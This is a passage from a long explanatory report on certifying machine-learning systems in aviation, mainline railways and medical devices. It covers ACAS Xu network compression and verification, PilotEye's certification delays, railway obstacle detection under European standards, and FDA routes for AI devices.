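Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the two regulators have reservations as well. EASA worried that the standard would arrive too late to support its rulemaking, and the FAA objected to the standard's emphasis on the development process. The FAA would rather see evidence about the finished network, such as its expected error, its sensitivity to small input changes and how completely the data covers the valid inputs.

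The disagreement is over what evidence can replace the missing traceability. DO-178C relies on process because a disciplined process has a long record of producing good conventional software. No such record exists for learned systems, which supports the FAA's view. But evidence about the finished network comes largely from testing, which cannot show that the network meets the strictest targets. An applicant for a critical function would probably need evidence about both the process and the finished network, and perhaps a third kind that nobody has yet worked out.

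### General rules or single projects

EASA is writing general rules for AI first. It sorts applications into three levels by how much they leave to people. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems act under a person's oversight, and Level 3 systems may operate with little or no human intervention. EASA published guidance for Level 1 in 2021 and added Level 2 in March 2024. On 10 November 2025 it issued NPA 2025-07, its first proposed regulation on AI, which sets general standards for Levels 1 and 2. Comments closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency had not yet responded to them, and that a second proposal would apply the standards to particular fields of aviation.

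The technical guidance has advanced further than the rules. In June, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its AI concept paper, which extends the guidance to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. EASA took comments until 12 August. The release was also later than planned, as *Towards certifiable AI in aviation* (2024) gave the end of 2025 as the expected date for Level 3 guidance and the end of 2027 for the rulemaking. In the meantime, EASA can approve individual products under special conditions, but at first it will not consider any with a learned component at level A or B.

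The FAA started from individual projects. When an applicant proposes something that existing guidance does not cover, it and the agency negotiate an issue paper, which sets out the problem and records how the applicant will show compliance. This lets the applicant proceed without waiting for a standard, but the applicant cannot know at the outset what the agency will accept. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA called this uncertainty a "barrier to market adoption". The agency planned to turn the lessons of several projects into position papers in early 2026, and thought that agreed methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years, or 2027 at the earliest.

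In one project, Collins Aerospace developed a small network that recommends a cruising altitude, and agreed with the FAA on a means of compliance for it in an approved issue paper. Approval of a product is a further step. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, present the agreement as evidence that existing processes can certify machine learning. It is good evidence for functions of this kind. The software is level D and only gives advice, and the network replaces a conventional algorithm that needs a lot of computing power. Engineers can presumably run that algorithm to find the right answer for any input, so they have the complete specification that a vision system lacks.

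Research on harder cases continues. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on a project that ran from 2021 to 2024, still recommends new standards and certification processes for AI. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), by researchers at GE, concerns software at the strictest assurance level. It uses the Overarching Properties, a framework that replaces DO-178C's list of objectives with three requirements. Developers must show that they defined the intended behaviour correctly, that the system delivers it, and that anything else the system does is harmless (innocuity).

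### PilotEye

PilotEye has been the longest-running test of these arrangements among well-documented products. Avidyne, an American avionics maker, developed it with Daedalean for small aircraft. A neural network uses camera images to detect other aircraft, drones, gliders and birds, including those without a transponder, which conventional traffic displays do not show. The network does not learn in flight, and the pilot decides how to respond to its warnings.

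Avidyne applied to the FAA in December 2021 for a supplemental type certificate, the approval needed to modify an existing aircraft design, and arranged for EASA to validate it at the same time. In April 2022, the FAA responded with an issue paper and EASA with the European equivalent. That July, Avidyne's head, Dan Schwinn, told AIN (2022) that Daedalean had worked with EASA on "what we think is certifiable".

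In a roadmap from about this time, Daedalean expected level C certification in 2023 for both traffic detection and a landing aid, and level B in 2024 for a system that could land an aircraft in an emergency. But in its 2020 roadmap, as Dmitriev and colleagues noted, EASA did not anticipate certifying any system based on machine learning before 2025.

The forecasts then slipped repeatedly. Schwinn told Aerospace Testing International that the target was "still certification this year", with some risk because the system was so new. Warwick later reported in *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use* that Daedalean expected certification at the end of 2024 or in early 2025. By June 2025 the date had moved to the end of 2025, according to AIN's *Situational Intelligence Empowering Pilots, Enabling Uncrewed Flight*. Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, repeated that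 date when Scerri (2025) interviewed him for *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era*.

Regulators check airborne software in four audits, which normally cover the plans, the development work, the verification and the final results. PilotEye had passed two by June 2025. *Daedalean PilotEye*, published that October by the American pilots' association AOPA, reported that the third was due to begin over the summer. The remaining audits were therefore those in which developers must present their verification evidence, the area where learned systems fit the old methods worst.

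Five years after the application, no approval appears to have been announced. No other safety-critical learned function seems to have been approved in 2025 or 2026 either, although Bezzecchi and colleagues had expected EASA's first approvals by the end of 2025. AOPA wrote that regulators had not yet certified any safety-critical AI for civil aviation. This excludes ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that the FAA credits to machine learning but that contains no neural network.

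The missing method accounts for part of the delay. Gouverneur told AOPA that nobody had tried the new concepts in practice before this project, and the two regulators were following each other's progress to arrive at the same approach. Avidyne and Daedalean had to help settle what would count as proof while they were still producing it. But other things slow certification projects too. Daedalean was a young company with a strong interest in giving optimistic dates, it was developing several other products at once, and in August 2025 a drone maker agreed to buy it. Avionics projects without AI also run late, and nobody can say how many of the five years are due to the network without knowing how late a conventional traffic detector from the same companies would have been.

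## What did engineers build instead of an uncertifiable network?

ACAS X, which uses tables of numbers instead of a neural network, entered service while PilotEye was still waiting for approval. It succeeds TCAS, the system that large airliners must carry to warn pilots of an impending collision and tell them to climb or descend. ACAS Xa is the version for airliners, and ACAS Xu, for uncrewed aircraft, can also order turns. The FAA's equipment standard for ACAS Xa took effect in February 2020. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that Europe approved ACAS Xa in March 2025 and that airlines are fitting it as they renew their avionics.

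The designers of ACAS Xu had chosen tables before anyone proposed a neural network, so regulators never rejected a network. Researchers later proposed one to fit the tables into an aircraft's computer. That network has become one of the most closely examined in aviation because, unusually, the right answers were available to check it against.

### A table worked out backwards

TCAS follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. For ACAS X, engineers described how aircraft are likely to move and how bad each outcome would be, and a computer calculated the best advisory for every situation. They wrote the description as a Markov decision process, a model in which the chances of what happens next depend only on the present situation and the action chosen. The computer used dynamic programming, which starts at the end of an encounter and works backwards.

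Suppose, with invented figures, that a near collision has a penalty of 1,000 points and ordering a turn has a penalty of 10. In one situation, a second before the aircraft pass, the chance of a near collision is 20 per cent if the aircraft flies straight on and 2 per cent if it turns. The average penalty is 0.20 × 1,000 = 200 points for flying on and 10 + 0.02 × 1,000 = 30 for turning. The computer stores both numbers and moves back a second, to a situation where flying on leads to the first situation 10 per cent of the time and to safety otherwise. Flying on now has an average penalty of only 0.10 × 30 = 3 points, because the aircraft can still turn later. Turning at once has a penalty of at least 10, so the best choice is to wait.

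In symbols, the cost $J$ of taking action $a$ in situation $s$ is

$$J(s,a) = C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\min_{a'} J(s',a')$$

where $C$ is the immediate cost, $P$ is the chance that situation $s'$ comes next, and the last term is the cost of acting as well as possible from then on.

The horizontal part of ACAS Xu describes a situation with seven numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its bearing and heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. For each situation, the table holds scores for five advisories ("clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right). Because sensors are imperfect, the aircraft's computer looks up several possible situations, weights their scores by likelihood, and picks the advisory with the best average. If several other aircraft are nearby, it combines the scores for each.

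People build the model and choose the costs, and a computer calculates ACAS X's table of advisories from them. In its roadmap, the FAA says that ACAS X uses "weighted risk models developed through machine learning". That description is defensible, because nobody wrote the advisories by hand and reinforcement learning uses the same mathematics, but the calculation does not fit a function to labelled examples, as training a network does. Anyone who doubts an entry in the table can recalculate it. Each entry is the expected cost of one advisory in one situation, whereas a single weight in a network has no such meaning on its own.

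### Too large for the aircraft

The full table of scores for ACAS Xu's turns takes up hundreds of gigabytes. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) started from a version that engineers had already reduced by a factor of 180. It covered 120 million situations with five scores each, which takes 2.4 GB at four bytes a score. The goal was to compress it to less than 120 MB. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) gives 512 MB as the memory of a current flight management computer and estimates that an aircraft would need at least 4 GiB to run the reduced table.

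Julian and colleagues explain that modern hardware could easily hold the table, but that certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive, so they wanted something that would run on older systems. The demand for assurance had therefore helped create the memory problem that the network was meant to solve.

Simpler compression had been enough for the vertical advisories of ACAS Xa, but it could not shrink the larger horizontal table enough. Decision trees of up to 100 MB chose the wrong advisory in more than 6 per cent of situations. A single 2.4 MB neural network reduced the error rate to 2 per cent, but took 50 times as long as the table to produce an answer. Julian and colleagues then divided the work among 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation. Together they use less than 3 MB and run slightly faster than the table.

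The first set of 45 networks raised the rate of near collisions in simulation by a quarter. After two changes to the training, the networks did about as well as the table. They had 1,451 near collisions per ten million simulated encounters and the table had 1,472, a difference that could well be due to chance. The networks reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often, but on this evidence the compression had worked.

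### What verification found

Simulations only sample a network's behaviour, so they can miss faults between the samples. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a program for proving that a property holds for every input in a stated range. Each of the 300 units in one of these networks passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Once the program fixes which units give zero, the remaining problem is linear arithmetic, which standard methods can search completely. But 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one. The program therefore starts with values that may break the rule for some units, repairs them one at a time, and splits the problem into separate cases only after repeatedly repairing the same unit. It ends with an input that violates the property or, rounding errors aside, a proof that none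 exists.

Katz and colleagues tried to verify ten properties. One was that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, and all 42 networks they tested passed. The program ran out of time on another property, about strong turns when the vertical separation is large. It also found an input on which one network contradicted the table, an error already seen in simulations. The checks that finished took about ten days of computing, even though the networks are tiny by present standards.

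These properties each concern a single network output, but avoiding a collision takes a series of outputs, each of which changes the next situation. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined whole encounters. They made assumptions that favored the system: perfect sensors, instant obedience to each advisory, and an intruder flying straight at constant speed. They then divided all possible collisions into about 1.3 million groups and worked backwards from each, second by second, to see whether the networks' advisories could have led there from a safe distance.

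They usually found a collision within a minute. In one encounter, a fast intruder was approaching from behind and the aircraft was already moving out of its path when the networks' advisory turned it back. In another, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right seconds before the collision, as the intruder's bearing passed from −180 to +180 degrees. Those two values describe the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input scale.

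Bak and Tran also measured how often random simulation would find a collision. With the two aircraft at the same height, 1.5 million simulated encounters produced about 17 collisions. When the aircraft started at different heights, the same number of encounters produced an average of 0.07 collisions, so a tester would need to simulate some 21 million encounters to expect one.

Many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a very fast intruder, a pairing that may be rare in practice. When Bak and Tran limited the aircraft to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they could prove the system safe, provided it rounded its inputs to a fixed grid. They ran only the networks, so their results don't show whether the table would have failed in the same encounters. The networks were also for an early prototype that nobody was proposing to put into service.

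### How an average hides the errors

*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the 45 networks with ACAS Xu tables, entry by entry. The networks agreed with the tables in 92 to 99 per cent of situations where the table entry was "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70 per cent of those where the entry was a turn.

The overall agreement depends on how many situations need no alert. Boniol and colleagues say that these fill a large part of the table but give no figure, so the shares below are assumptions. The first network they tested matched 97.76 per cent of the no-alert entries and 57.44 per cent of the others. If 95 per cent of entries need no alert, its overall agreement is

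$$0.95 \times 97.76 + 0.05 \times 57.44 \approx 95.7 \text{ per cent}$$

| Assumed share of no-alert entries | Network's overall agreement | Agreement of a system that never alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 89.7% | 80% |
| 90% | 93.7% | 90% |
| 95% | 95.7% | 95% |
| 99% | 97.4% | 99% |

If more than about 96 per cent of the table's entries are no-alert, a device that always reports "clear of conflict" would never prevent a collision, yet it would match the table more often than the network does.

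Some of the disagreement behind the low figures for turns, perhaps most of it, may come from changes to the tables and not from compression, because the networks were almost certainly not trained on these tables. The networks cover nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation, while the tables cover ten. Julian and colleagues' table held 120 million situations in all, while each of Boniol and colleagues' five tables holds nearly 90 million. Boniol and colleagues also cite the ACAS Xu standard of December 2020, which is later than the networks. A mismatch is also not always dangerous, since a strong left turn in place of a weak one counts the same as a turn the wrong way.

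Julian and colleagues avoid the first of these problems because they compared their early single network with the table it was trained on. The network matched 98 per cent of all entries but only 90 to 94 per cent of those that ordered a turn. This gap is much smaller, but the overall average still doesn't show it.

### Storing the mistakes

If engineers have the whole table, they can find every entry that a network gets wrong and store the correct answer. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey et al., 2021) proposed this method, called a safety net, for ACAS Xu. In flight, the computer uses the stored advisory if the current situation is among the stored exceptions, and otherwise it runs the network. A less accurate network is just as safe under this arrangement but needs a longer list of exceptions.

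The network's developers also no longer need a separate test set. Christensen and colleagues trained and tested on the same complete table, because it contains no unseen cases and the aim was to memorise it. They argue that an error of exactly zero on the table more than satisfies EASA's request for a generalisation bound. Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues had made a similar argument for certification in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (2022), with the table as the specification.

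Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for two simplified public systems, HCAS for turns and VCAS for climbs and descents. The HCAS networks were right on 99.65 per cent of entries, and the system takes up about 5 MB including the exceptions. The VCAS networks were right on 97.77 per cent. They take up less than 2 MB, but the exceptions bring the total to about 234 MB. That would fit in 512 MB, though not in the 120 MB that Julian and colleagues had aimed for.

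The safety nets store only the best advisory for each situation, not the scores. A plain list of those advisories, at one byte each, would take about 2 MB for HCAS and 36 MB for VCAS, which is less than the safety net takes in both cases. Christensen and colleagues estimate that tighter packing would shrink the VCAS safety net to about 20 MiB, smaller than the one-byte list. The real systems are also much bigger. HCAS fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, and allowing the full range of speeds and distances would raise the number of situations per network from about 54,000 to some 1.2 billion.

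The guarantee of zero error applies only at the table's grid points. HCAS has entries for intruders at 48,000 and 56,000 feet, but none in between. Christensen and colleagues therefore round a value such as 51,000 feet to the nearest entry before consulting the exceptions or the network. The system can then receive only a finite number of inputs, all of which they have checked. Rounding can change the advisory near a boundary between two advisories, but Julian and colleagues' table had the same limitation because it also used the nearest entry between grid points.

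If the network receives the unrounded distance instead, checking its answers at 48,000 and 56,000 feet doesn't guarantee its answer at 51,000. To cover the distances in between, Damour and colleagues divided the space between grid points into boxes and used verification programs to show that the network's answers throughout a box were consistent with the table. Any box that failed went into the safety net. This gives a stronger guarantee, but they managed it only for aircraft at the same height and for one pair of speeds, and even that required 304,000 boxes.

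### Compressing the table exactly

Boniol and colleagues used a binary decision diagram instead of the network. It looks up an entry through a series of yes-or-no questions, each about one binary digit of one of the numbers describing the situation. Thirty such questions would lead to about a billion separate endings if all of them were always asked, but large parts of the table are alike. If every intruder beyond a certain distance gets "clear of conflict", one or two questions about distance are enough to determine all of those entries. Where two branches would continue identically, the diagram stores the continuation once.

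Asking the questions in a better order cut the diagram for one of the tables from about 902,000 decision points to 484,000. The finished program is exact, which Boniol and colleagues confirmed by comparing it with every table entry. It has about 1.5 million lines of generated code, too many for a reviewer to usefully read, but the complete comparison makes up for much of the difficulty of reviewing it.

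| Method | System | What it keeps | Size | Plain list of advisories, one byte each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five score tables | ACAS Xu, turns | All scores | 4,720 MB | 449 MB |
| Five decision diagrams | ACAS Xu, turns | Best advisory | 12 MB | 449 MB |
| Safety net | HCAS | Best advisory | 5 MB | 2 MB |
| Safety net | VCAS | Best advisory | 234 MB | 36 MB |

The diagrams are therefore nearly 40 times smaller than a plain list of the same advisories. On one small embedded board, a diagram also answered faster than the networks, taking 7 microseconds on average compared with 514.

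The diagrams leave out the scores. Boniol and colleagues acknowledge that without them the system can handle only one intruder at a time, because ACAS Xu deals with several by combining their scores. The usual method of allowing for sensor error, which averages scores over several possible situations, would not work either. Christensen and colleagues' safety nets have the same two limits. Adding the scores to the diagrams would take about 15 more bits per situation and make the diagrams much larger, a problem Boniol and colleagues leave open. Neither substitute appears to have gone through certification.

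An exact copy also preserves any faults in the original. Boniol and colleagues tested their diagrams against Katz and colleagues' properties and found that the tables violated some. One property requires a strong right turn when a nearby intruder approaches from the left. Katz and colleagues had proved it for a single network, but the tables violate it in some situations where the previous advisory was already a right turn. Either the table is wrong there or the property is too simple, and comparing a copy with the table cannot show which. Katz and colleagues had faced the same problem when 35 networks failed another property, and they decided on reflection that the behaviour was acceptable.

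### What a camera lacks

Both substitutes depend on a complete table of reference answers, which lets engineers list a network's errors, correct them and count what remains. Collins Aerospace's altitude adviser probably has the same advantage. But engineers can also compress the exact answers in such a table without a network, so a network is worth using only if it is smaller or faster. For single encounters in ACAS Xu, a network could improve little on the decision diagram's size or speed.

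Even the work that did not use the table relied on a precise description of the input. Katz and colleagues could state "the intruder is directly ahead" as a range of bearings, and Bak and Tran could define a collision as a distance of less than 500 feet with no vertical separation. Nobody has such a description of a truck in a camera image, so a verification program has no property of this kind to prove. It can show that small changes to a particular image leave the network's answer unchanged, but a person still has to identify what the image contains.

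Nobody could compile such a table for a camera either. Even at 100 by 100 pixels and 256 shades of grey, there are about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible images, and no calculation like the one behind ACAS X would supply the right answer for each. The developers of the runway camera have correct answers only for images that somebody has labelled. They could build a safety net from the labelled images their network gets wrong, but the camera would almost never produce the same image again.

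## Why do driverless trains run mostly on closed lines?

Railways have run driverless trains since the 1980s by keeping people off the track, so they did not have to teach a machine to recognise a person in a camera image. According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), automatic metros need a controlled environment, completely new infrastructure and new trains. Main lines run through open country and across roads. No fully automatic product was available for them, according to Siemens Mobility's final report on safe.trAIn, a German research project that ended in March 2025 (Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß, *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*).

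Engineers rank trains by grade of automation (GoA):

| Grade | Who does what |
|---|---|
| GoA0 | The driver drives by sight, with no automatic protection |
| GoA1 | The driver drives, and equipment can brake the train if the driver passes a stop signal or goes too fast |
| GoA2 | The train runs itself between stops, while the driver starts it, works the doors and watches the track |
| GoA3 | Nobody sits in the cab, but an attendant on board works the doors and can take over |
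| GoA4 | No driving staff are on board, though a control centre can intervene |

The difficult step is from GoA2 to GoA3, because nobody is then looking out of the front window.

### Closing the line

On a driverless metro, the signalling system tracks which train occupies which stretch of line and sends each train a limit on how far it may go. An onboard computer applies the brakes if the train would overrun that limit. The inputs are a few well-defined quantities such as position and speed, so engineers can write complete requirements and trace them to the code in the usual way.

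The remaining hazard is people and objects on the track. Tunnels and fences keep most of them out, and many metros have platform doors that open only when a train is standing behind them. Nuremberg's U2 and U3 lines, driverless since 2008, rely on sensors instead. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, describes cameras and radar on the platforms, an alarm that is triggered when anyone enters the tunnel, and detectors in the track bed that stop the train if someone falls in. These detectors monitor a fixed area that should be empty, so they only have to register that something is there, and no machine-learned component needed certifying.

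This approach is expensive to extend. Germany's main-line network is more than 30,000 kilometres long and has thousands of level crossings.

### What a driver can see, and when it helps

Deutsche Bahn's rules, which Meller and colleagues quote, require the driver to watch the track, signals, level crossings and overhead line for irregularities that could endanger the train. *Documentation of use cases for Perception system* (2025), from the EU's rail research partnership, Europe's Rail, includes fires on embankments, flooding, and broken or buckled rails among such irregularities. A driver knows roughly what "irregularity" means, but for a machine, engineers must specify what size of object it has to detect, at what distance and in what light. The machine must also identify the track its train is on, since a person standing beside the next track may be in no danger.

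Distance matters most because trains brake slowly. A train travelling at 160 km/h covers 44.4 metres a second. If it brakes at 0.7 m/s², it needs

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{44.4^2}{2 \times 0.7} \approx 1{,}410 \text{ metres}$$

and takes about a minute to stop. People cannot see nearly that far with any reliability. In German field experiments cited by Tagiew and Balaji (2025), in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, the median distance at which drivers noticed a person was 240 metres, and at night it was less than 60. The table assumes that the driver brakes the instant the person comes into view.

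| Speed | Braking distance | Speed on reaching a person first seen at 240 m |
|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 88 m | Stops in time |
| 100 km/h | 550 m | 75 km/h |
| 160 km/h | 1,410 m | 146 km/h |

At high speed, a driver can often do little more than sound the horn. Tagiew and Balaji cite an analysis of accident records from one European region, which estimated that drivers can avoid about 28 per cent of collisions in good visibility (margin of error 16 to 40 per cent) and only 12 per cent across all conditions. Requiring a driverless train to stop for every obstacle therefore sets a higher standard than human drivers meet.

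It seems fairer to require a machine to be at least as good as the driver, but that means measuring how well drivers perform. Meller and colleagues use a driver error rate of 1 per cent, from a 1993 thesis. This is compatible with the poor collision figures because it describes how often drivers fail at their task, while the collision figures include cases in which even a perfect driver could not have stopped in time.

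Tagiew and Balaji, who work at a research centre attached to the German railway authority, published 711 measurements from 43 qualified drivers, who sounded the horn in two simulators when they saw an orange or brown cube by the track. The data includes the drivers' reaction times but not how many cubes they missed, which a certifier would most want to know. The drivers met as many as eight cubes in about half an hour, whereas safe.trAIn's analysts concluded that a regional train meets a dangerous obstacle less than once a year. People who expect a cube every few minutes are probably more alert than a driver at the end of a quiet shift, so the simulator results may set the standard too high.

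### Three ways to accept a risk

Three European standards cover most of the evidence for a new railway control system. EN 50126 covers safety work over the system's whole life, EN 50129 covers the safety case, and EN 50716 covers software. Under EU Regulation 402/2013, developers can show that a risk is acceptable by following recognised codes of practice, comparing the system with a similar one that has proved safe in use (a reference system), estimating the risk explicitly, or combining these methods.

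Developers of learned perception have no code of practice. The safe.trAIn partners examined more than 80 standards, drafts and other documents, and found that most were not based on enough practical experience to recommend methods for a particular safety integrity level. EN 50716 gives developers no method to apply, though accounts of it differ. Meller and colleagues write that it expressly recommends against using AI, while Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, a paper on the same project, write only that an annex describes the challenges in abstract terms.

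The reference system would be the human driver. Tagiew and Balaji argue that the regulation permits this because it requires similar, not identical, functions and interfaces. They report a consensus that an ordinary colour camera is similar enough to an eye. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, is not obviously similar. Adding it can make a train safer but harder to approve, because the developer may have to find another reference system or use one of the other two methods.

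Matching the driver's average performance would not be enough to show that a learned function is safe either. Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2024) warn in *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* that a good average can hide rare situations that the function consistently handles badly.

Explicit estimation requires a credible failure rate. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, calculated one for freight trains running at up to 120 km/h. They judged that a single detector based on machine learning could not meet their target of one missed obstacle in 10 million hours. Their design pairs a neural network with conventional image processing and reports an obstacle if either finds one. Three such pairs feed a voting stage. By their calculation the system meets the target, and they call it certifiable today. The result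 depends on the detectors failing independently, which the researchers propose to check with a statistical test, and on a large collection of images that represents the obstacles trains will meet.

There is also no agreed safety target for obstacle detection. The safe.trAIn partners settled on missing no more than 1 per cent of dangerous obstacles, which they equate with SIL 2, while Gleirscher and colleagues used SIL 3. If a train runs for 5,000 hours a year and meets one dangerous obstacle a year, missing 1 per cent of them means one miss every 500,000 hours, which is 20 times the rate that Gleirscher and colleagues allow.

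### What safe.trAIn left undone

A developer can show with 95 per cent confidence that a detector meets a target miss rate of 1 per cent by testing it in 300 independent encounters without a miss, which is a small test by aviation's standards. The same assurance for each of 20 combinations of weather, light and obstacle takes 6,000 encounters. The detector must also avoid false alarms, because each one could stop the train.

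safe.trAIn began in January 2022, with Siemens Mobility working alongside research institutes, standards bodies and three of Germany's TÜV inspection organisations. The partners designed a system to detect people and large objects on the track. It combined cameras with lidar and learned detectors with conventional ones, and monitors watched for signs that any of them had become unreliable. Real test runs on a working railway are difficult to arrange, so the partners tested mostly in a virtual test field, with simulated images and recordings of dummies on a private railway site in Berlin.

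*Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues, 2023) explains that railway software normally changes at intervals of months or years because each reassessment takes so long. A learned detector, however, will probably need retraining whenever operators find something it handles badly. The partners also built software that reruns the tests and updates the affected parts of the safety case after each change, but an independent assessor would still have to accept the result.

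The TÜV organisations judged the overall approach plausible, with reservations because the system was only a prototype. Their opinion covered the concept and did not approve the system for use. The partners had never aimed to produce a complete safety case. They dropped a planned analysis of reliability and maintenance because the choice of sensors varied too much with the route, and they replaced a planned explicit risk analysis with the comparison to a driver.

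Zeller and Schnitzer report that the project partners found suitable methods for most of the 22 safety concerns specific to AI. However, the partners could not show that simulated images were close enough to real ones, which weakens any test result that depends on simulation. They also could not show that the detector was reliable in unusual cases, or that it would detect when conditions had drifted from its training data. They did not address how to measure the detector's uncertainty.

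### Slow trains and empty country

Other projects have tested the technology on real trains. In Sensors4Rail, Deutsche Bahn and partners including Siemens Mobility fitted a Hamburg suburban train with cameras, radar, lidar and a digital map. In a 2021 demonstration, the train located itself and detected objects around it while a driver stayed in charge. The French national railway, SNCF, launched a programme in 2018 to build prototype autonomous passenger and freight trains by 2023. It tested partly automated trains with drivers on board, but no driverless main-line service followed.

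More recent demonstrations have removed the driver by giving the train an easier task. In the AutomatedTrain project, Siemens Mobility and Deutsche Bahn ran a train at GoA4 on the open network, according to Global Railway Review's *Siemens Mobility proves fully automated GoA4 train operation*. The train was moving to and from its parking place, and Digitale Schiene Deutschland, Deutsche Bahn's digital rail programme, lists the limits as no passengers and a maximum speed of 40 km/h. At that speed, 88 metres of clear view is enough to stop, and drivers already make these movements by sight. Europe's Rail's *Results of automatically stabling* (2026) describes a similar demonstrator that also ran over a main line, with staff in Utrecht ready to drive it remotely.

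China is attempting much higher speeds. *CRRC unveils the world's first driverless train* (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2025) describes a GoA4 prototype, designed for 200 km/h, for a new 86-kilometre line between Beijing and Xiong'an. The builders of a new line can keep people and road vehicles off it from the start.

The main exception to closed lines is AutoHaul, the mining company Rio Tinto's driverless railway in Western Australia. Its trains are 2.4 kilometres long and carry iron ore from 16 mines over a 1,700-kilometre network. Rio Tinto began running them automatically in early 2017 with a driver on board to monitor, and ran the first one with nobody on board that October, according to RailTech's *Rio Tinto gains accreditation for autonomous train operations*. Australia's rail safety regulator accredited the system in May 2018. In Rail Skills Hub's *Rio Tinto’s driverless train system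 was a world first in rail technology*, a member of the project team said that winning over the regulator was "one of the biggest challenges".

AutoHaul shows that a regulator will approve long-distance trains with nobody on board, but it is weak evidence that a regulator would approve perception based on machine learning on a line through towns. This is because few people live near AutoHaul's track, one company controls the mines, trains and railway, and a loaded ore train takes so long to stop that a camera could seldom prevent a collision.

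No standard route for approving learned systems has appeared since. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* (2026), a survey from October, calls the lack of one a major barrier to using neural networks in safety-critical railway equipment. safe.trAIn led to two German specifications, one on terminology and one on describing operating conditions. These help developers write a safety case but do not establish how much evidence is enough.

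### Where assurance is not the obstacle

Factors other than unsolved AI assurance problems can also keep drivers on trains, as in American metros. These metros could copy driverless systems that other countries have run for decades without learned perception, but *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human* (McMurray, 2026) reports that almost every US transit system still requires a driver or operator on board. Honolulu has a fully automated line, while Washington and Los Angeles are planning theirs. The US debate is about safety and whether lower labour costs would repay the large initial expense. Washington's trains had some automatic features when the system opened 50 years ago, but the metro stopped using them after a fatal crash in 2009 and brought them back only in the past two years.

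Main lines also need modern signalling before they need automatic obstacle detection. Fully automatic driving builds on the equipment for GoA2, which in Europe is usually the European Train Control System (ETCS), and installing it is slow. Britain was still preparing for its first digitally signalled high-speed services in December 2026, when Network Rail's *Grand Central fleet approval brings digitally-signalled high speed services closer* reported regulatory approval for one operator's trains. Trains commonly last 30 years or more, so an approved obstacle detector would spread slowly unless operators paid to refit their existing fleets.

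Labour gives reasons both for and against driverless trains. Drivers' unions have an obvious reason to resist them, and Rio Tinto began talks with workers' representatives early. But Meller and colleagues put a shortage of drivers first among the reasons to automate. It is hard to tell how much union opposition has delayed main-line projects, because there has been no main-line product for unions to oppose.

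Sometimes the technology is not good enough yet. ProRail (2023), which manages the Dutch network, reported on a trial of automatic shunting in which the system could not read the position of the points accurately enough, especially at complicated junctions. The project had one locomotive to collect training images. A certification standard would not have made the system more accurate, but Tagiew and Balaji point out that developers need a clear performance target before they can work out how much data to collect and what it will cost.

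## How did medical AI reach the market, and what was left out?

Developers of railway obstacle detectors still have no agreed target for how well a detector must perform, but makers of medical AI have usually been able to use a similar product already on sale as the benchmark. The FDA has authorized well over a thousand AI devices for sale in the United States, most of them this way, but nearly all do one narrow job and leave the decision to a clinician.

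The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* page had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The yearly figures in The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* begin in 1995, when PAPNET was approved, and rise from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025. Radiology accounts for 76 per cent of the devices and cardiology for about 10 per cent. A study described in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* found few devices in many of the specialities that do much of the country's clinical work.

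Radiology suits learned systems because hospitals keep scans in digital archives, often with a report and a later biopsy result attached. A company can test its software on thousands of these old scans without involving patients. A family doctor's consultation leaves no comparable record. Radiologists also normally read each new scan themselves, which limits the harm from a software mistake, as human review did with PAPNET.

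The amount of proof required is also manageable, as it was for PAPNET, because a medical regulator weighs a device's benefits against its risks and against the imperfect care patients get without it. A test that misses one case in eight can be worth having if patients would otherwise not be tested.

### Substantial equivalence

American law gives device makers three main routes to market. The last column shows how many AI devices had taken each route by August 2024, as reported by RAPS (2025), a professional society for regulatory specialists.

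| Route | When it applies | What the maker must show | AI devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A similar device is already on sale | The new device is substantially equivalent to it | 877 (97%) |
| De Novo | The device is new in kind, but its risk is low or moderate | Stated controls give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | 22 (2%) |
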